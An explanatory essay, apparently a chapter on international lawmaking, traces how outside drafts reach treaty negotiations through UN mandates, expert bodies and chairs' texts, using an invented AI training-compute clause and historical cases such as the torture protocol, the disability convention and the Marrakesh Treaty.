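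In the summer of 2025, governments were working on the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. Under the June draft, two officials would "facilitate consultations on a Resolution on AI governance" (United Nations, 2025). Under the July draft, officials would instead "hold intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" (United Nations, 2025). Negotiations are a firmer commitment than consultations, because governments would be bargaining over agreed wording. But neither a General Assembly resolution nor a declaration is normally a treaty.

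The resolution that the Assembly adopted in August gave the Dialogue itself a milder task, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from a civil society project on digital policy, quotes. Here it is beside four other mandates:

| Talks | Task | What the words promise |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI, 2025 | "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" | An exchange of views |
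| Working group on nuclear disarmament, 2013 | "develop proposals to take forward" disarmament negotiations | Ideas that another body may use |
| Human rights working group, 2004 | "to elaborate a draft declaration" | A text, but not a treaty |
| Conference on crimes against humanity, 2024 | "to elaborate and conclude a legally binding instrument" | An attempt to finish a treaty |
| Conference on nuclear weapons, 2017 | "to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons" | An attempt at a treaty with its central rule already chosen |

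"Elaborate" means to draw up a text in detail, but it does not specify the kind of text. For example, the title of the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Commission on Human Rights Resolution 2004/59* (2004) refers to a group elaborating a declaration. "Conclude" adds the aim of finishing. "Legally binding instrument" specifies the form, although states can still fail to agree or decline to ratify the result.

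"Consider" is weaker than all of these except "discuss". A body can consider a draft for years without changing it. Governments sometimes combine it with a stronger verb, as when they asked a group on autonomous weapons to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than sixty ministers attended the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue stayed within its mandate and produced a summary by its two co-chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", among them that AI holds promise and that countries have unequal access to computing power. A delegation could have handed out a complete draft AI treaty at the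 meeting, but the participants had no mandate to amend it.

### The route through an expert body

Authors can also try to interest an official expert body, which then writes its own draft. The UN's usual body for this is the International Law Commission, whose 34 members are independent lawyers. *Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* (Lavalle Arroyo and Jaiteh, 2025) describes the most recent long example. Lavalle Arroyo and Jaiteh represented Mexico and The Gambia in the talks that led to the 2024 mandate in the table.

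In 2008 Leila Sadat, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, started an initiative that brought scholars together to write a convention on crimes against humanity. The initiative prompted the International Law Commission to take up the subject, but the Commission wrote its own articles. It finished them in 2019 and recommended that states negotiate a convention based on them.

The articles went to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which deals with legal questions and customarily adopts resolutions by consensus. For three years it only "took note" of them. Kulovesi and colleagues advise delegations drafting UN texts to "note" a report they are reluctant to approve and to "welcome" or "endorse" one they support.

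Normally the committee's officers introduce its resolutions and revise them until nobody objects, even if that means the committee takes no action. In 2022 Mexico and The Gambia used their right as member states to introduce a resolution themselves. It gained 86 co-sponsors and led to eleven days of discussion on the articles over two years.

States then bargained over the mandate. Three of the four written responses to the first draft were requests to send the articles back to the Commission. In the fourth, which was more constructive, six African states and the United Arab Emirates asked for longer talks and a chance to propose other wording.

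| | First draft | Later draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | First half of 2026 | Early 2027 and early 2028 | Early 2028 and 2029 |
| Basis for negotiation | The Commission's articles, with states' comments | A compiled text | The articles together with governments' amendments |
| Aim | A legally binding instrument | A legally binding instrument | A legally binding instrument |

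The middle version comes from a draft before the UN General Assembly, and the last from the General Assembly's *United Nations Conference of Plenipotentiaries on Prevention and Punishment of Crimes* (2024). The sponsors kept the aim of a binding agreement, but in exchange they accepted a longer timetable and gave up the articles' position as the sole starting text. After six hours of final talks, the committee adopted the resolution by consensus, with 99 co-sponsors.

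Governments begin negotiating while they prepare for the conference. They met for two weeks in January 2026 to discuss the articles and had until 30 April to submit amendments. According to the United Nations, they will meet again in April 2027 to prepare the compiled text and recommend rules of procedure. A group that wanted to change an article after the April 2026 deadline was too late for the compiled text and would need a delegation willing to raise the point later.

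An expert body's draft has advantages over one by private authors, because it comes with official commentaries and governments have usually commented on it for years. The Sixth Committee took up another such project in the same month, when Jamaica introduced a resolution to turn articles on protecting people in disasters into a convention (UN Press). But the conference will first meet twenty years after Sadat's initiative, and a delay that long would be a problem for limits on AI training.

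The Commission also lacks engineers. It could write competent articles on a state's duty to control companies, but someone else would have to define a chip cluster. The UN's AI panel has technical members, but its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so states would need to give it a new mandate before it could draft a treaty. A temporary group of lawyers and engineers with a one-year deadline would probably be better suited to drafting an AI agreement than either body.

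### Which text goes on the table

Once states have a mandate, they have to agree which document to amend. Kulovesi and colleagues describe two different ways of producing that document. For the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, governments asked the secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the talks, to write a basic text. For the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers genetically modified organisms, the secretariat drafted the less controversial provisions while governments submitted wording on the main issues. The chair later assembled a negotiating text from these submissions.

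A chair can also start from a text that one government has put forward, and would then normally ask that government to explain it. This is the most direct way for an outside draft to enter a negotiation, but the sponsoring government's officials must understand the draft well enough to defend it, including the parts they didn't write.

Negotiators use several names for the documents that follow:

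| Name | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | A first full version for discussion, which commits nobody | Usually the chair, co-facilitators or secretariat |
| Compilation text | Delegations' proposals gathered in one document | The chair or secretariat arranges it; delegations decide what goes in |
| Chair's text | The chair's own proposal for a compromise | The chair, until delegations accept, amend or reject it |
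| Rolling text | A working version that changes as talks proceed | The chair issues each version; delegations supply the changes |
| Bracketed text | Any of these with disputed words in square brackets | Any delegation can ask for brackets |

The labels overlap. A chair may write a zero draft, and delegations can turn it into a rolling text within a week.

An outside author would prefer a compilation to nothing, since it can include the sponsor's wording. But compilations grow quickly. One article in the biosafety talks began "The Party of [import][export][may][shall][notify]" because delegations had not agreed which country should act, or whether it was required to.

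A chair's text can remove this clutter, and the outside draft with it, but states don't have to accept the new text. On the fifth day of the biosafety session in Cartagena, in February 1999, the chair introduced a text that differed significantly in some of its main provisions from the draft delegations had been using. Governments had planned to finish the protocol at that session, but they did not adopt it until January 2000.

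### How much power the chair has

Delegations hide how far they are willing to compromise, so a bargain that everybody could accept may go unnoticed. Tallberg (2009), in *Formal leadership*, argues that states empower chairs to overcome problems of this kind. Chairs can use that power to make agreement more likely, and also to steer it towards the outcome they prefer.

Two UN climate summits provide some evidence that the way talks are run affects whether states agree. The 2009 summit in Copenhagen broke down, and its formal session could only "take note" of a political accord. States reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The 'power of process'* argues that power and interests had stayed largely constant, and that changes in how the hosts and the UN ran the talks explain much of the difference. Two summits cannot settle the question, and delegations in Cancún also knew that another public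 failure might discredit the whole process.

Chairs can do less when delegations distrust them. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, a study of climate talks, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) found that negotiators let a chair mediate on substance when they believe the chair is competent and acts in good faith and in everyone's interest. Blavoukos and Bourantonis point out that negotiators can also restrict an overassertive chair. Under the usual rules, delegations can collectively overrule the chair's decisions.

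The chair is therefore an important reader for outside authors. Kulovesi and colleagues say that chairs often take the views of non-state participants into account when they propose wording. A chair could easily borrow a few clear definitions, but adopting a campaign group's whole treaty would be riskier, because delegations that disliked the group might stop trusting the chair.

### The advantage of the first text, and its limits

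The first negotiating text sets the structure of the negotiations. If it has an article on inspections, delegations will argue about how inspectors should work, but if it has none, a delegation that wants inspections must first persuade the others to discuss them. The text also supplies default wording for the many provisions that few delegations care about. States content with that wording can stay silent, while a state that wants a change has to notice the problem, write an alternative and explain it.

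Governments act as if the choice of starting text matters. Respected experts wrote the crimes against humanity articles, and states had studied them for years, but several states still refused to start from those articles alone and insisted on a compiled text. Kulovesi and colleagues advise each delegation to consider who should write the initial text and whether it would properly reflect the delegation's views.

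The advantage is probably smallest for the most controversial provisions. Every delegation will notice a limit on training, and any of them can put the number in brackets. The advantage is larger for procedures and technical definitions.

States also discard texts they did not ask for. In 2003 a UN body of independent human rights experts, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved draft norms on the responsibilities of companies. Its parent body, the UN Commission on Human Rights, was made up of governments. The following spring, in a decision included in its *Draft report of the Commission* (2004), the Commission thanked the experts and found "useful elements and ideas" in their work. But it recommended an official statement that the document "has not been requested by the Commission" and "has no legal standing", and that the experts should not do any monitoring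 based on it.

This case is stronger evidence than the neglect of a campaign group's draft would be, because the norms were drafted within the UN's own human rights system. Many businesses and some governments disliked the contents, so the lack of a request may not have been why governments rejected the norms, but it gave opponents an easy objection. A sponsor can remove that objection by first obtaining a mandate, even a modest one to prepare a draft.

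When states held a conference to ban nuclear weapons in 2017, they worked from the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) rather than the nuclear model. The conference's president circulated this draft between the two sessions. The president was the Geneva ambassador of Costa Rica, the model's first sponsor, but did not simply table the model. It was a poor fit because it explained in detail how to dismantle nuclear arsenals, and the states that had arsenals stayed away. The new mandate called for a prohibition, which needed a much shorter text.

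An AI draft could easily have the same mismatch. MIRI wrote its articles for an agreement led by the United States and China. If a coalition without either country opened talks on testing and incident reports, most of those articles would be no use to it, however well drafted.

### An invented clause from proposal to adoption

Suppose that a small state persuades others to negotiate a binding AI treaty and tables this article, with the limit from two of the outside drafts:

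> No Party shall train a model above 10^24 FLOP.

The sentence is clear but has a serious gap. Companies train most large models, and the words restrain only governments. Three kinds of state ask for changes:

- A state with leading AI companies wants a limit of 10^26, an exemption for military models and permission to exceed the limit after giving notice. It would also like to add "as appropriate".
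- A wealthy state without such companies wants the rule to cover private developers, and wants an agency with the power to inspect.
- A developing country wants access to the models that others are allowed to keep.

The secretariat puts all of this into the next version:

> 1\. [No Party shall train] [Each Party shall [, as appropriate,] ensure that no person in its territory trains] a [non-military] model above [10^24] [10^26] FLOP [unless that Party has notified the Agency in advance].
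>
> 2\. [The Agency may inspect any site where it suspects a breach.]
>
> 3\. [Parties with such models shall give developing countries access to them.]

Paragraph 1 now has three possible openings, two possible limits and two optional phrases, which makes 24 versions. Each of the other two paragraphs may be kept or deleted, so delegations have 96 possible texts even if nobody proposes new wording. They discuss the brackets in small groups that usually exclude observers, so the people who wrote the original draft may not be there to explain why they chose 10^24.

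The chair talks to each side privately and proposes a compromise:

> 1\. Each Party shall prohibit any person in its territory from training a non-military model above 10^25 FLOP unless that Party has notified the Agency ninety days in advance.
>
> 2\. The Agency may inspect the site of any such training.
>
> 3\. Parties shall promote access to such models for developing countries.

The chair has replaced "ensure" with "prohibit". Kulovesi and colleagues warn negotiators about "ensure" because it means to guarantee. Under the earlier wording, a state would have broken the treaty if a company trained a model in secret, even if the government had done everything it could to prevent the training. A duty to prohibit requires the state to make and apply a law. "Shall promote" is a common way to soften a duty, and the developing country would have trouble proving that anyone had breached paragraph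 3.

Delegations accept the outline, but the state with AI companies refuses inspections without its consent. The developing country gives up paragraph 3 for a mention in the preamble, where negotiators often put points that they could not get into the articles. In exchange it gets a vote on future limits. The lawyers then notice that a company could train a model to just under the limit, stop, and later train it further. They close that gap, and editors check that the six language versions match. The conference adopts this:

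> 1\. Each Party shall prohibit any person in its territory from using more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train or further train a non-military model, unless that Party has notified the Agency at least ninety days before the total exceeds that limit.
>
> 2\. The Agency may inspect the site of such training with the consent of that Party.
>
> 3\. The Conference of the Parties may change the limit by a three-quarters majority.

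| | As tabled | As adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Not covered | Covered |
| Effect of the limit | Ban | Ninety days' notice |
| Limit | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Military models | Covered | Exempt |
| Inspection | None | With the host's consent |
| Changing the limit | Formal amendment | Three-quarters vote |

The sponsor has lost the ban, and the limit is now ten times higher. On MIRI's figures, a cluster of a thousand H100 chips would have reached the original limit in less than twelve days, but can now run for almost four months before the rule applies. However, the treaty covers companies, closes the loophole for further training and gives other governments three months' warning of the largest civilian runs. This is better than the sentence the sponsor tabled if it mainly wanted information, but if it believed that any run above 10^24 FLOP might be catastrophic, the treaty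 doesn't achieve the sponsor's main aim.

The state with AI companies could have proposed its own article first, perhaps "Each Party shall encourage its companies to notify the Agency of large training runs". The other delegations would then have had to argue for every stronger word, and might have ended with a voluntary notice system. Opening with a ban may have helped the sponsor get a compulsory notice system. It may equally have kept a state with large AI companies away from the talks, and then even a perfectly drafted limit would cover very little training.

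## Outside drafts that reached negotiation in human rights, humanitarian law and copyright

The invented clause on AI training lost its ban during the talks but came to cover private companies. Real outside drafts have changed in similar ways. Private organisations wrote early drafts of four treaties that states later adopted, on war victims, prisons, disability and books for blind people. Two other outside drafts, on crimes against humanity and severe environmental damage, have reached governments but have not become law.

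| Subject | Outside draft | Route to governments | One clause in the outside draft | The same point in the latest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War victims | International Committee of the Red Cross, May 1948 | Red Cross conference in Stockholm, 1948; diplomatic conference in Geneva, 1949 | Both sides in a civil war apply the conventions' principles | 1949: both sides apply a short list of minimum rules |
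| Visits to places of detention | International Commission of Jurists and Swiss Committee against Torture, 1980 | Costa Rica, at the UN Commission on Human Rights | Visits "in all circumstances" | 2002: a state may temporarily object, for example on grounds of national defence |
| Rights of disabled people | Submissions from many groups, including a network of psychiatric patients, 2003 | UN working group of governments and organisations, 2004 | A ban on unwanted medical interventions | 2006: a general right to respect for physical and mental integrity |
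| Books for blind people | World Blind Union, 2008 | Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay, at the World Intellectual Property Organization, 2009 | Companies may sometimes make accessible copies for profit | 2013: the main permission covers non-profit work only |
| Crimes against humanity | Academic initiative, 2010 | International Law Commission articles, 2019; UN conference in 2028 and 2029 | Institutions to supervise the convention | 2019: none, though some governments have since proposed a monitoring mechanism |
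| Ecocide | Panel of lawyers, June 2021 | Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa, at the International Criminal Court, September 2024 | A definition of the crime | 2024: proposed with the same definition, not adopted |

### The Red Cross and the Geneva Conventions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss organisation but has worked with governments on the laws of war since the 1860s. After the Second World War it set out to revise the treaties on wounded soldiers, sailors and prisoners of war, and to add one on civilians. The title page of the ICRC's *Draft Revised or New Conventions for the Protection of War Victims* (1948) acknowledges help from government experts, national Red Cross societies and other humanitarian associations.

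A Red Cross conference in Stockholm, which government delegates also attended, approved the drafts that August. Switzerland then convened a conference of states, which met from April to August 1949. According to the Final Act of the Diplomatic Conference of Geneva (1949), delegates worked from the four Stockholm drafts.

The ICRC's text would have obliged both sides in a civil war or colonial conflict to apply the principles of the conventions. Several governments feared that this would protect rebels and hamper a state putting down an uprising. The conference replaced the proposal with what is now Article 3 of all four conventions. It requires each side, "as a minimum", to treat humanely people who are not fighting, and it bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and punishment without a fair trial. Article 3 was much narrower than the proposal because it left out the detailed rules on matters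 such as prison camps. It was also the first time states had accepted treaty rules of this kind for wars inside their own borders.

Delegates wanted many other changes. The Swiss Federal Political Department's *Final Record of the Diplomatic Conference of Geneva of 1949* has 376 annexes on the four conventions. Most are proposed amendments, and 200 of the 376 concern the convention on civilians. The other three conventions revised older treaties, so governments had already settled much of their wording.

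The Stockholm conference asked the ICRC to do more work on how states should punish violations. In December 1948, the ICRC gathered a small group of experts in Geneva, including the Cambridge professor Hersch Lauterpacht, to draft articles on this. The Stockholm conference had not approved these articles, so the ICRC needed a government to propose them, and the Dutch delegation did so in 1949. States rewrote them but kept a duty to search for people accused of the worst violations and bring them to trial.

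### Visits to places of detention

In 1976 Jean-Jacques Gautier, the Genevan founder of the Swiss Committee against Torture, proposed preventing torture through a system of prison visits. His committee and the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of lawyers, turned the idea into a draft protocol, a treaty that supplements another treaty. Costa Rica submitted it to the UN Commission on Human Rights on 6 March 1980, as the International Commission of Jurists' *Torture* (1980) records.

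Costa Rica immediately asked the Commission to put the draft aside until states had finished the main convention against torture, which they did in 1984. The delay probably helped, because by the time of the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Letter dated 15 January 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (1991), nineteen European states had ratified a regional convention with a very similar system of visits.

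It also made the 1980 text obsolete, because the UN now had a Committee against Torture and the old draft proposed a separate body with no links to it. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) therefore brought experts from 21 countries to Geneva for three days in late 1990, and with Costa Rica's consent they wrote a replacement. In March 1992 the UN Commission on Human Rights created a working group to draft a protocol, with Costa Rica's text as the basis for its discussions.

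The mandate was very favourable to the outside author, but the talks still lasted ten years. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the working group on a draft optional protocol* (2002) contains three rival texts. Mexico, with Latin American support, emphasised national inspectors, while the EU emphasised an international team. The United States distributed a draft at the final session that made international visits voluntary. Egypt and Cuba wanted states to be able to refuse access on national security grounds, and Japan questioned whether an international body should have unlimited powers to inspect.

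The chair, Elizabeth Odio Benito of Costa Rica, combined the Latin American and European approaches in her own text. The United States and Egypt said it could not serve as a basis for consensus. The General Assembly still adopted the protocol in December 2002, by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions.

Article 10 of the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Draft Optional Protocol to the Draft International Convention against Torture* (1980) would have allowed delegates to visit any place of detention "in all circumstances and without previous notice". The adopted text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2006), omits this phrase and requires inspectors to notify states of their programme of visits.

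This limits surprise inspections less than it might seem, because under the 1980 draft the government would also have known that a mission was coming, though not which prisons it would visit. The adopted protocol still lets inspectors choose the places they visit and interview prisoners without witnesses. The more important change is Article 14, which lets a state object to a visit for a pressing reason, such as a riot in the prison, a natural disaster or a threat to national defence or public safety. The reason must temporarily prevent the visit, and a declared state of emergency is not enough.

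Some of the changes strengthened the system. Each party must now also maintain an independent national body with access to every place of detention, which neither the 1980 draft nor the 1991 replacement had required. These national inspectors are probably the main reason that visits can be regular, because the international team started with ten members, who could visit only a few countries a year.

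### Organisations inside the disability talks

Mexico proposed a convention on disability at the UN in 2001. In 2003, the committee of governments in charge of the talks asked a working group to prepare a first text. According to the United Nations, the group consisted of 27 governments, 12 NGOs and the South African Human Rights Commission. It met for two weeks in January 2004 and had drafts from China, India, Mexico, Venezuela, the EU and the committee's chair, along with submissions from many organisations.

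One of the twelve NGOs was the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry (WNUSP), which represents people who have had psychiatric treatment, often against their will. In its *Submission to the United Nations Ad Hoc Committee* (2003), WNUSP asked for a ban on unwanted medical interventions as a form of torture or ill-treatment. It also asked for a ban on any confinement based "in whole or in part" on disability.

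The working group accepted much of this. The United Nations' *Draft Article 11* required states to protect disabled people from "forced interventions or forced institutionalisation" intended to correct an impairment. According to a footnote, some members wanted to permit both practices under legal safeguards.

The draft then went back to the full committee, where only governments could decide. The EU proposed exceptions for people judged unable to make a decision and for cases of imminent danger. New Zealand wanted to move forced treatment out of the article on torture, because a ban on torture allows no exceptions. In comments on the United Nations' *Article 11*, disability advocates replied that they could accept other wording or a flexible timetable, but not a text with permanent exceptions.

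Neither the ban on forced treatment nor the exceptions survived. Article 17 of the adopted *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* is a single sentence on respect for physical and mental integrity, and it does not mention forced treatment. The ban on confinement partly survived in Article 14, under which the existence of a disability "shall in no case justify" depriving someone of liberty. But the article omits the words "in part", so governments can argue that they may still detain a person who has a disability and is also dangerous.

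Refusing exceptions may have been the right decision. In 2014 the expert committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 17 and several other articles as prohibiting forced psychiatric treatment. Many governments dispute this interpretation, which the committee cannot enforce, but it would have been much harder to reach if the treaty had contained the EU's exceptions.

The working group's article on legal capacity, which includes the power to sign a contract or manage one's own money, changed less. The United Nations' *Draft Article 9* recognised "full legal capacity" on an equal basis with others, and the adopted article kept equal legal capacity but dropped the word "full".

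### Books for blind people

Converting a book into Braille or audio can infringe copyright unless the law makes an exception. Some countries had exceptions, but these often did not let a charity send the finished copy abroad, so libraries in different countries converted the same books separately. The World Blind Union, an international federation of blind people's organisations, drafted a treaty to permit both the conversion of books and the exchange of copies between countries.

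The World Blind Union distributed its treaty text informally in November 2008, according to the sponsors' timetable in WIPO (2010), a document of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN's agency for copyright and patents. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay formally introduced the text in May 2009. They openly credited the union. The full title of WIPO's *Proposal by Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay, Relating to Limitations and Exceptions* (2009) names it as the treaty's proposer.

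Intellectual Property Watch's *Proposed WIPO Treaty on Visually Impaired Access Gets Deeper Look* (2009) reports that, according to participants, nobody immediately objected to the proposal. But governments disagreed more and more sharply about what to do with it and with other exceptions to copyright. *Previous draft treaty texts*, a list by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), shows that the United States, the EU and the African Group each presented a text in June 2010. The EU's was a recommendation, which would not have been binding.

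States adopted the Marrakesh Treaty in June 2013. It permits making accessible copies and exchanging them across borders, which were the World Blind Union's main aims, but it is narrower than the union's draft in at least two ways. One is that the treaty's main permission is for non-profit work. The draft also let companies make accessible copies for profit in some circumstances, for instance if no equivalent was reasonably available and the copyright owner received notice and adequate payment.

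The range of works covered also shrank. HuffPost, in an article critical of the film and publishing industries, reports that a joint text of June 2011, supported by the United States and the EU among others, covered any work protected by the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The United States later proposed a narrower definition, and the final treaty covers only works in the form of text, notation and related illustrations. This excludes films but includes almost everything a library for blind people would want to lend.

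### Two drafts still before governments

Academics working with Leila Sadat published a full draft convention on crimes against humanity in 2010, nine years before the International Law Commission finished the articles that states are now considering.

The scholars' draft included institutions to supervise the convention, but the Commission's articles did not. International Law Blog's *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes against Humanity* (2026) reports that governments have now submitted a significant number of amendments, some of which would create a monitoring mechanism. Governments may therefore still revive a clause from an outside draft after it has been dropped at an early stage.

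At the first preparatory session, in January 2026, governments elected Declan Smyth of Ireland as chair. Xinhua's *Preparatory Committee For UN Conference On Crimes Against Humanity Opens 1st Session* reports that Smyth had to postpone forming the bureau, the group of officers who help run the talks, because Russia and some other countries objected.

A panel led by the lawyers Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow finished a definition of the crime of ecocide in June 2021. It would cover "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows they are substantially likely to cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term. UCLA Law's Kate Mackintosh was deputy co-chair of the panel. According to the school, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa used this definition in September 2024 when they proposed adding the crime to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International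 Criminal Court.

Jojo Mehta, who leads Stop Ecocide International, says in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that the initiative has moved "at rocket speed". That fairly describes how quickly the idea reached an official agenda. But the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) also has sections on proposals from six other governments, and Mexico first made its proposal on nuclear weapons in 2009.

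If states cannot reach consensus on a new crime, two-thirds of the court's members must vote for it, and it then applies only to those that accept it. Specialists have not agreed on the wording. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, debate whether the definition is too broad or vague and whether it suits this court. The panel's wording has not changed, mostly because governments have not yet started to negotiate over it.

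### Whether the drafts caused the treaties

A treaty can resemble an earlier outside draft without having come from it, because governments may already have held the same ideas. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) offers a way to test for influence. It defines influence as an NGO intentionally transmitting information that changes how negotiators behave, so a researcher needs evidence that the NGO passed on information and that negotiators acted differently because of it. To find that evidence, the researcher follows the documents in order, compares them with other evidence, and asks what would probably have happened without the NGO.

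*NGO Diplomacy* (Betsill and Corell, eds., 2008) distinguishes effects on the negotiating process from effects on the outcome. An organisation has moderate influence if it gets its subject onto the agenda but does not affect the agreement, and high influence only if its work can be linked to the agreement itself. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the method to talks on desertification and greenhouse gases, and found that NGOs had more influence over the desertification treaty. One plausible reason is that limits on greenhouse gases threatened much larger economic interests.

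By this standard, the torture protocol is probably the best evidence that an outside draft can influence a treaty. Costa Rica named Gautier as the source of the idea in its 1991 letter, the 1992 mandate made the redrafted text the basis for talks, and the adopted protocol still centres on the system of visits. Without the draft, another government might have proposed extending the European system worldwide, but Gautier's idea had inspired that system too, and no government presented a full alternative to Costa Rica's text until 2001.

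The World Blind Union's draft seems to have affected the treaty's legal form as well as its contents. States might well have acted on accessible books without it, but in 2010 some of the most powerful delegations preferred weaker instruments. Because a complete treaty text had four sponsors (Mexico joined in 2010), those delegations had to argue against a binding agreement, which is harder than not proposing one.

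DINF's *UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities*, daily notes from the Disability Convention's working group, records that on 7 January 2004 the NGO Inclusion International criticised the EU's draft for prohibiting forced intervention only when it amounted to degrading treatment. The working group's text then protected against all forced interventions meant to correct an impairment. This is the sequence one would expect if the NGOs had influence, though a sympathetic government could have made the same argument in private.

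According to the United Nations, governments were still using the working group's text as the basis for discussion in early 2005. When the chair later produced a new version, he told delegations in a letter published by the United Nations that he had "not attempted a wholesale rewriting". The organisations therefore helped to write a text that shaped the rest of the talks. They are much less likely to have caused the convention to exist, since several governments had brought their own drafts.

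Accounts by participants, whether campaigners or diplomats, need more caution. In a later manual, WNUSP writes that everyone in the working group "had an equal voice". But according to the official report, the group had no mandate to negotiate a final text, so its members did not necessarily have an equal say over the convention. Downie (2020), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, checked interviews about climate talks against colleagues' accounts and archives because people may exaggerate their own importance.

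The Geneva Conventions are the hardest case to assess. The 1949 conference clearly worked from the ICRC's drafts, but government experts had helped write those drafts, so some of the wording that states accepted probably came from states themselves. The ICRC was legally an outsider, but it had a role in lawmaking that no AI organisation has.

### The drafts that failed

Four adopted treaties are weak evidence of how likely a typical outside draft is to succeed. Suppose people outside government write 100 drafts. Governments sponsor 20, and 4 of those become treaties, while the 80 without a sponsor all fail. Someone who studied only the four successes would find that each had a sponsor and might conclude that sponsorship nearly guarantees a treaty, even though 16 of the 20 sponsored drafts failed.

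It is unknown how many outside drafts fail to reach negotiation, partly because a draft that no government presents usually leaves no official record. But some failures are well documented. The model Nuclear Weapons Convention had two sponsors for years and never reached negotiation, and governments disowned the 2003 norms on companies although an official expert body had written them. Nearly every feature of the successful cases, including expert authors, a willing state and official circulation, also appears in one of these two failures.

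The ICRC's next major draft is a better comparison, because it had the same author and used much of the same method as in 1949. In 1957 the ICRC presented rules on protecting civilians to a Red Cross conference in New Delhi. The ICRC's *Final Record Concerning the Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1958) contains the debates. The rules would have banned weapons whose harmful effects, including those of radioactive material, could escape the control of the people using them. That would have covered most uses of nuclear weapons. Governments showed little interest, and no treaty conference followed.

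The ICRC's *Drafting history 1977 Additional Protocols* lists the 1957 rules among the preparatory documents for two treaties that states adopted twenty years later. The first of those treaties has detailed rules on protecting civilians from attack. It has no article on nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have declared that its new rules do not apply to those weapons. The ICRC's standing and skill had not declined since 1949, so the 1957 draft probably fared worse because it threatened a weapon on which the strongest states relied.

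A second reason for caution is that it's often too early to call a draft a failure. By 1990, Costa Rica's protocol had made no progress at the UN in ten years, and an observer could reasonably have given up on it. It may also be too early to judge today's AI drafts, though their drafters think there is much less time.

Comparing clauses within the successful treaties partly avoids the problem, since each treaty has both failures and successes. States kept the general system (visits, equal rights, accessible copies) and narrowed the clauses that would have burdened them or their industries most. This pattern comes from only four treaties, but it is consistent with the 1957 case.

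### What carries over to AI

A persistent sponsor would almost certainly help an AI text too. Costa Rica supported the torture protocol for 22 years, and one of its citizens chaired the final talks. It was not a powerful country, so Norway, Kenya or Singapore could do the same for an AI text.

Willingness to replace an old draft matters even more for AI. The 1980 protocol became outdated because the UN had created a new committee. An AI draft that sets a numerical threshold for training computation could become outdated within a year or two, as chips and algorithms improve. Its drafters would have to revise it repeatedly, and their sponsor would have to keep up with the changes.

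Regional experience also helped, because when Costa Rica returned to the Commission in 1991, it could point to a working system in Europe. A coalition's trials of AI testing or incident reporting could provide a similar working example for an AI agreement.

The advantage of expertise carries over less well to AI. Blind readers and former psychiatric patients had knowledge that diplomats lacked, and no company could withhold it from them. Outside authors on AI may understand chips and algorithms better than foreign ministries do, but much of what they would need to know about the most capable systems is confidential.

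The treaties on prisons and books also work without the states that stayed out. The United States voted against the torture protocol and has never joined, but inspectors can still protect prisoners in countries that have joined. Two small countries can exchange Braille books under the books treaty even if their neighbours have not joined. By contrast, a limit on frontier training would lose most of its value if it left out the United States or China.

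The comparison is weakest on inspections. A prison visitor can look at a cell and talk to the person in it, but an inspector in a data centre cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model. The inspector would need records, software or measuring devices that might reveal secrets. If governments objected to unlimited inspection of prisons, they will object more strongly to unlimited inspection of technology they see as a source of military and economic power.

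The compromise on objections would also work badly for AI. If a government delays a prison visit by a few days, inspectors can usually still interview the prisoners, examine injuries and read the records. But a very large data centre could pass MIRI's proposed training limit within hours, so a company could finish an illegal run and erase the logs while its government delayed inspectors on national defence grounds. AI negotiators who borrow the protocol's exception should at least require monitoring to continue during any delay.

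Outside authors would probably do better to begin with provisions that expose fewer secrets and are useful even in a small group of states. Article 15 of the torture protocol is a promising model. It forbids officials from punishing any person or organisation for giving information to the inspectors, "whether true or false". An AI treaty could use almost the same words to protect engineers who report dangerous training runs, but it would also need to cover punishment by private employers.

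## Consensus rules and what happens when they block a treaty

A clause protecting whistleblowers, like any other, gets into a treaty only if enough delegations agree to adopt the text, and the forum's rules set how many are enough. In several weapons talks, those rules have let a few governments block a treaty that most others wanted.

Under consensus, the chair declares a text adopted if no delegation formally objects. A government with doubts can stay silent, but a single determined government can block the text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, treaty conferences by default adopt texts by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Delegations therefore often argue over procedure before they discuss substance.

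Suppose 128 states attend a conference. Under consensus, any one of them can block the treaty. If they vote instead and eight abstain, a two-thirds majority is 80 of the 120 votes, so opponents need 41 to block it. The choice of rule affects the text long before any vote, because negotiators working by consensus have to satisfy the government that wants the least. If they can vote, they may ignore that government, but it will then probably not join.

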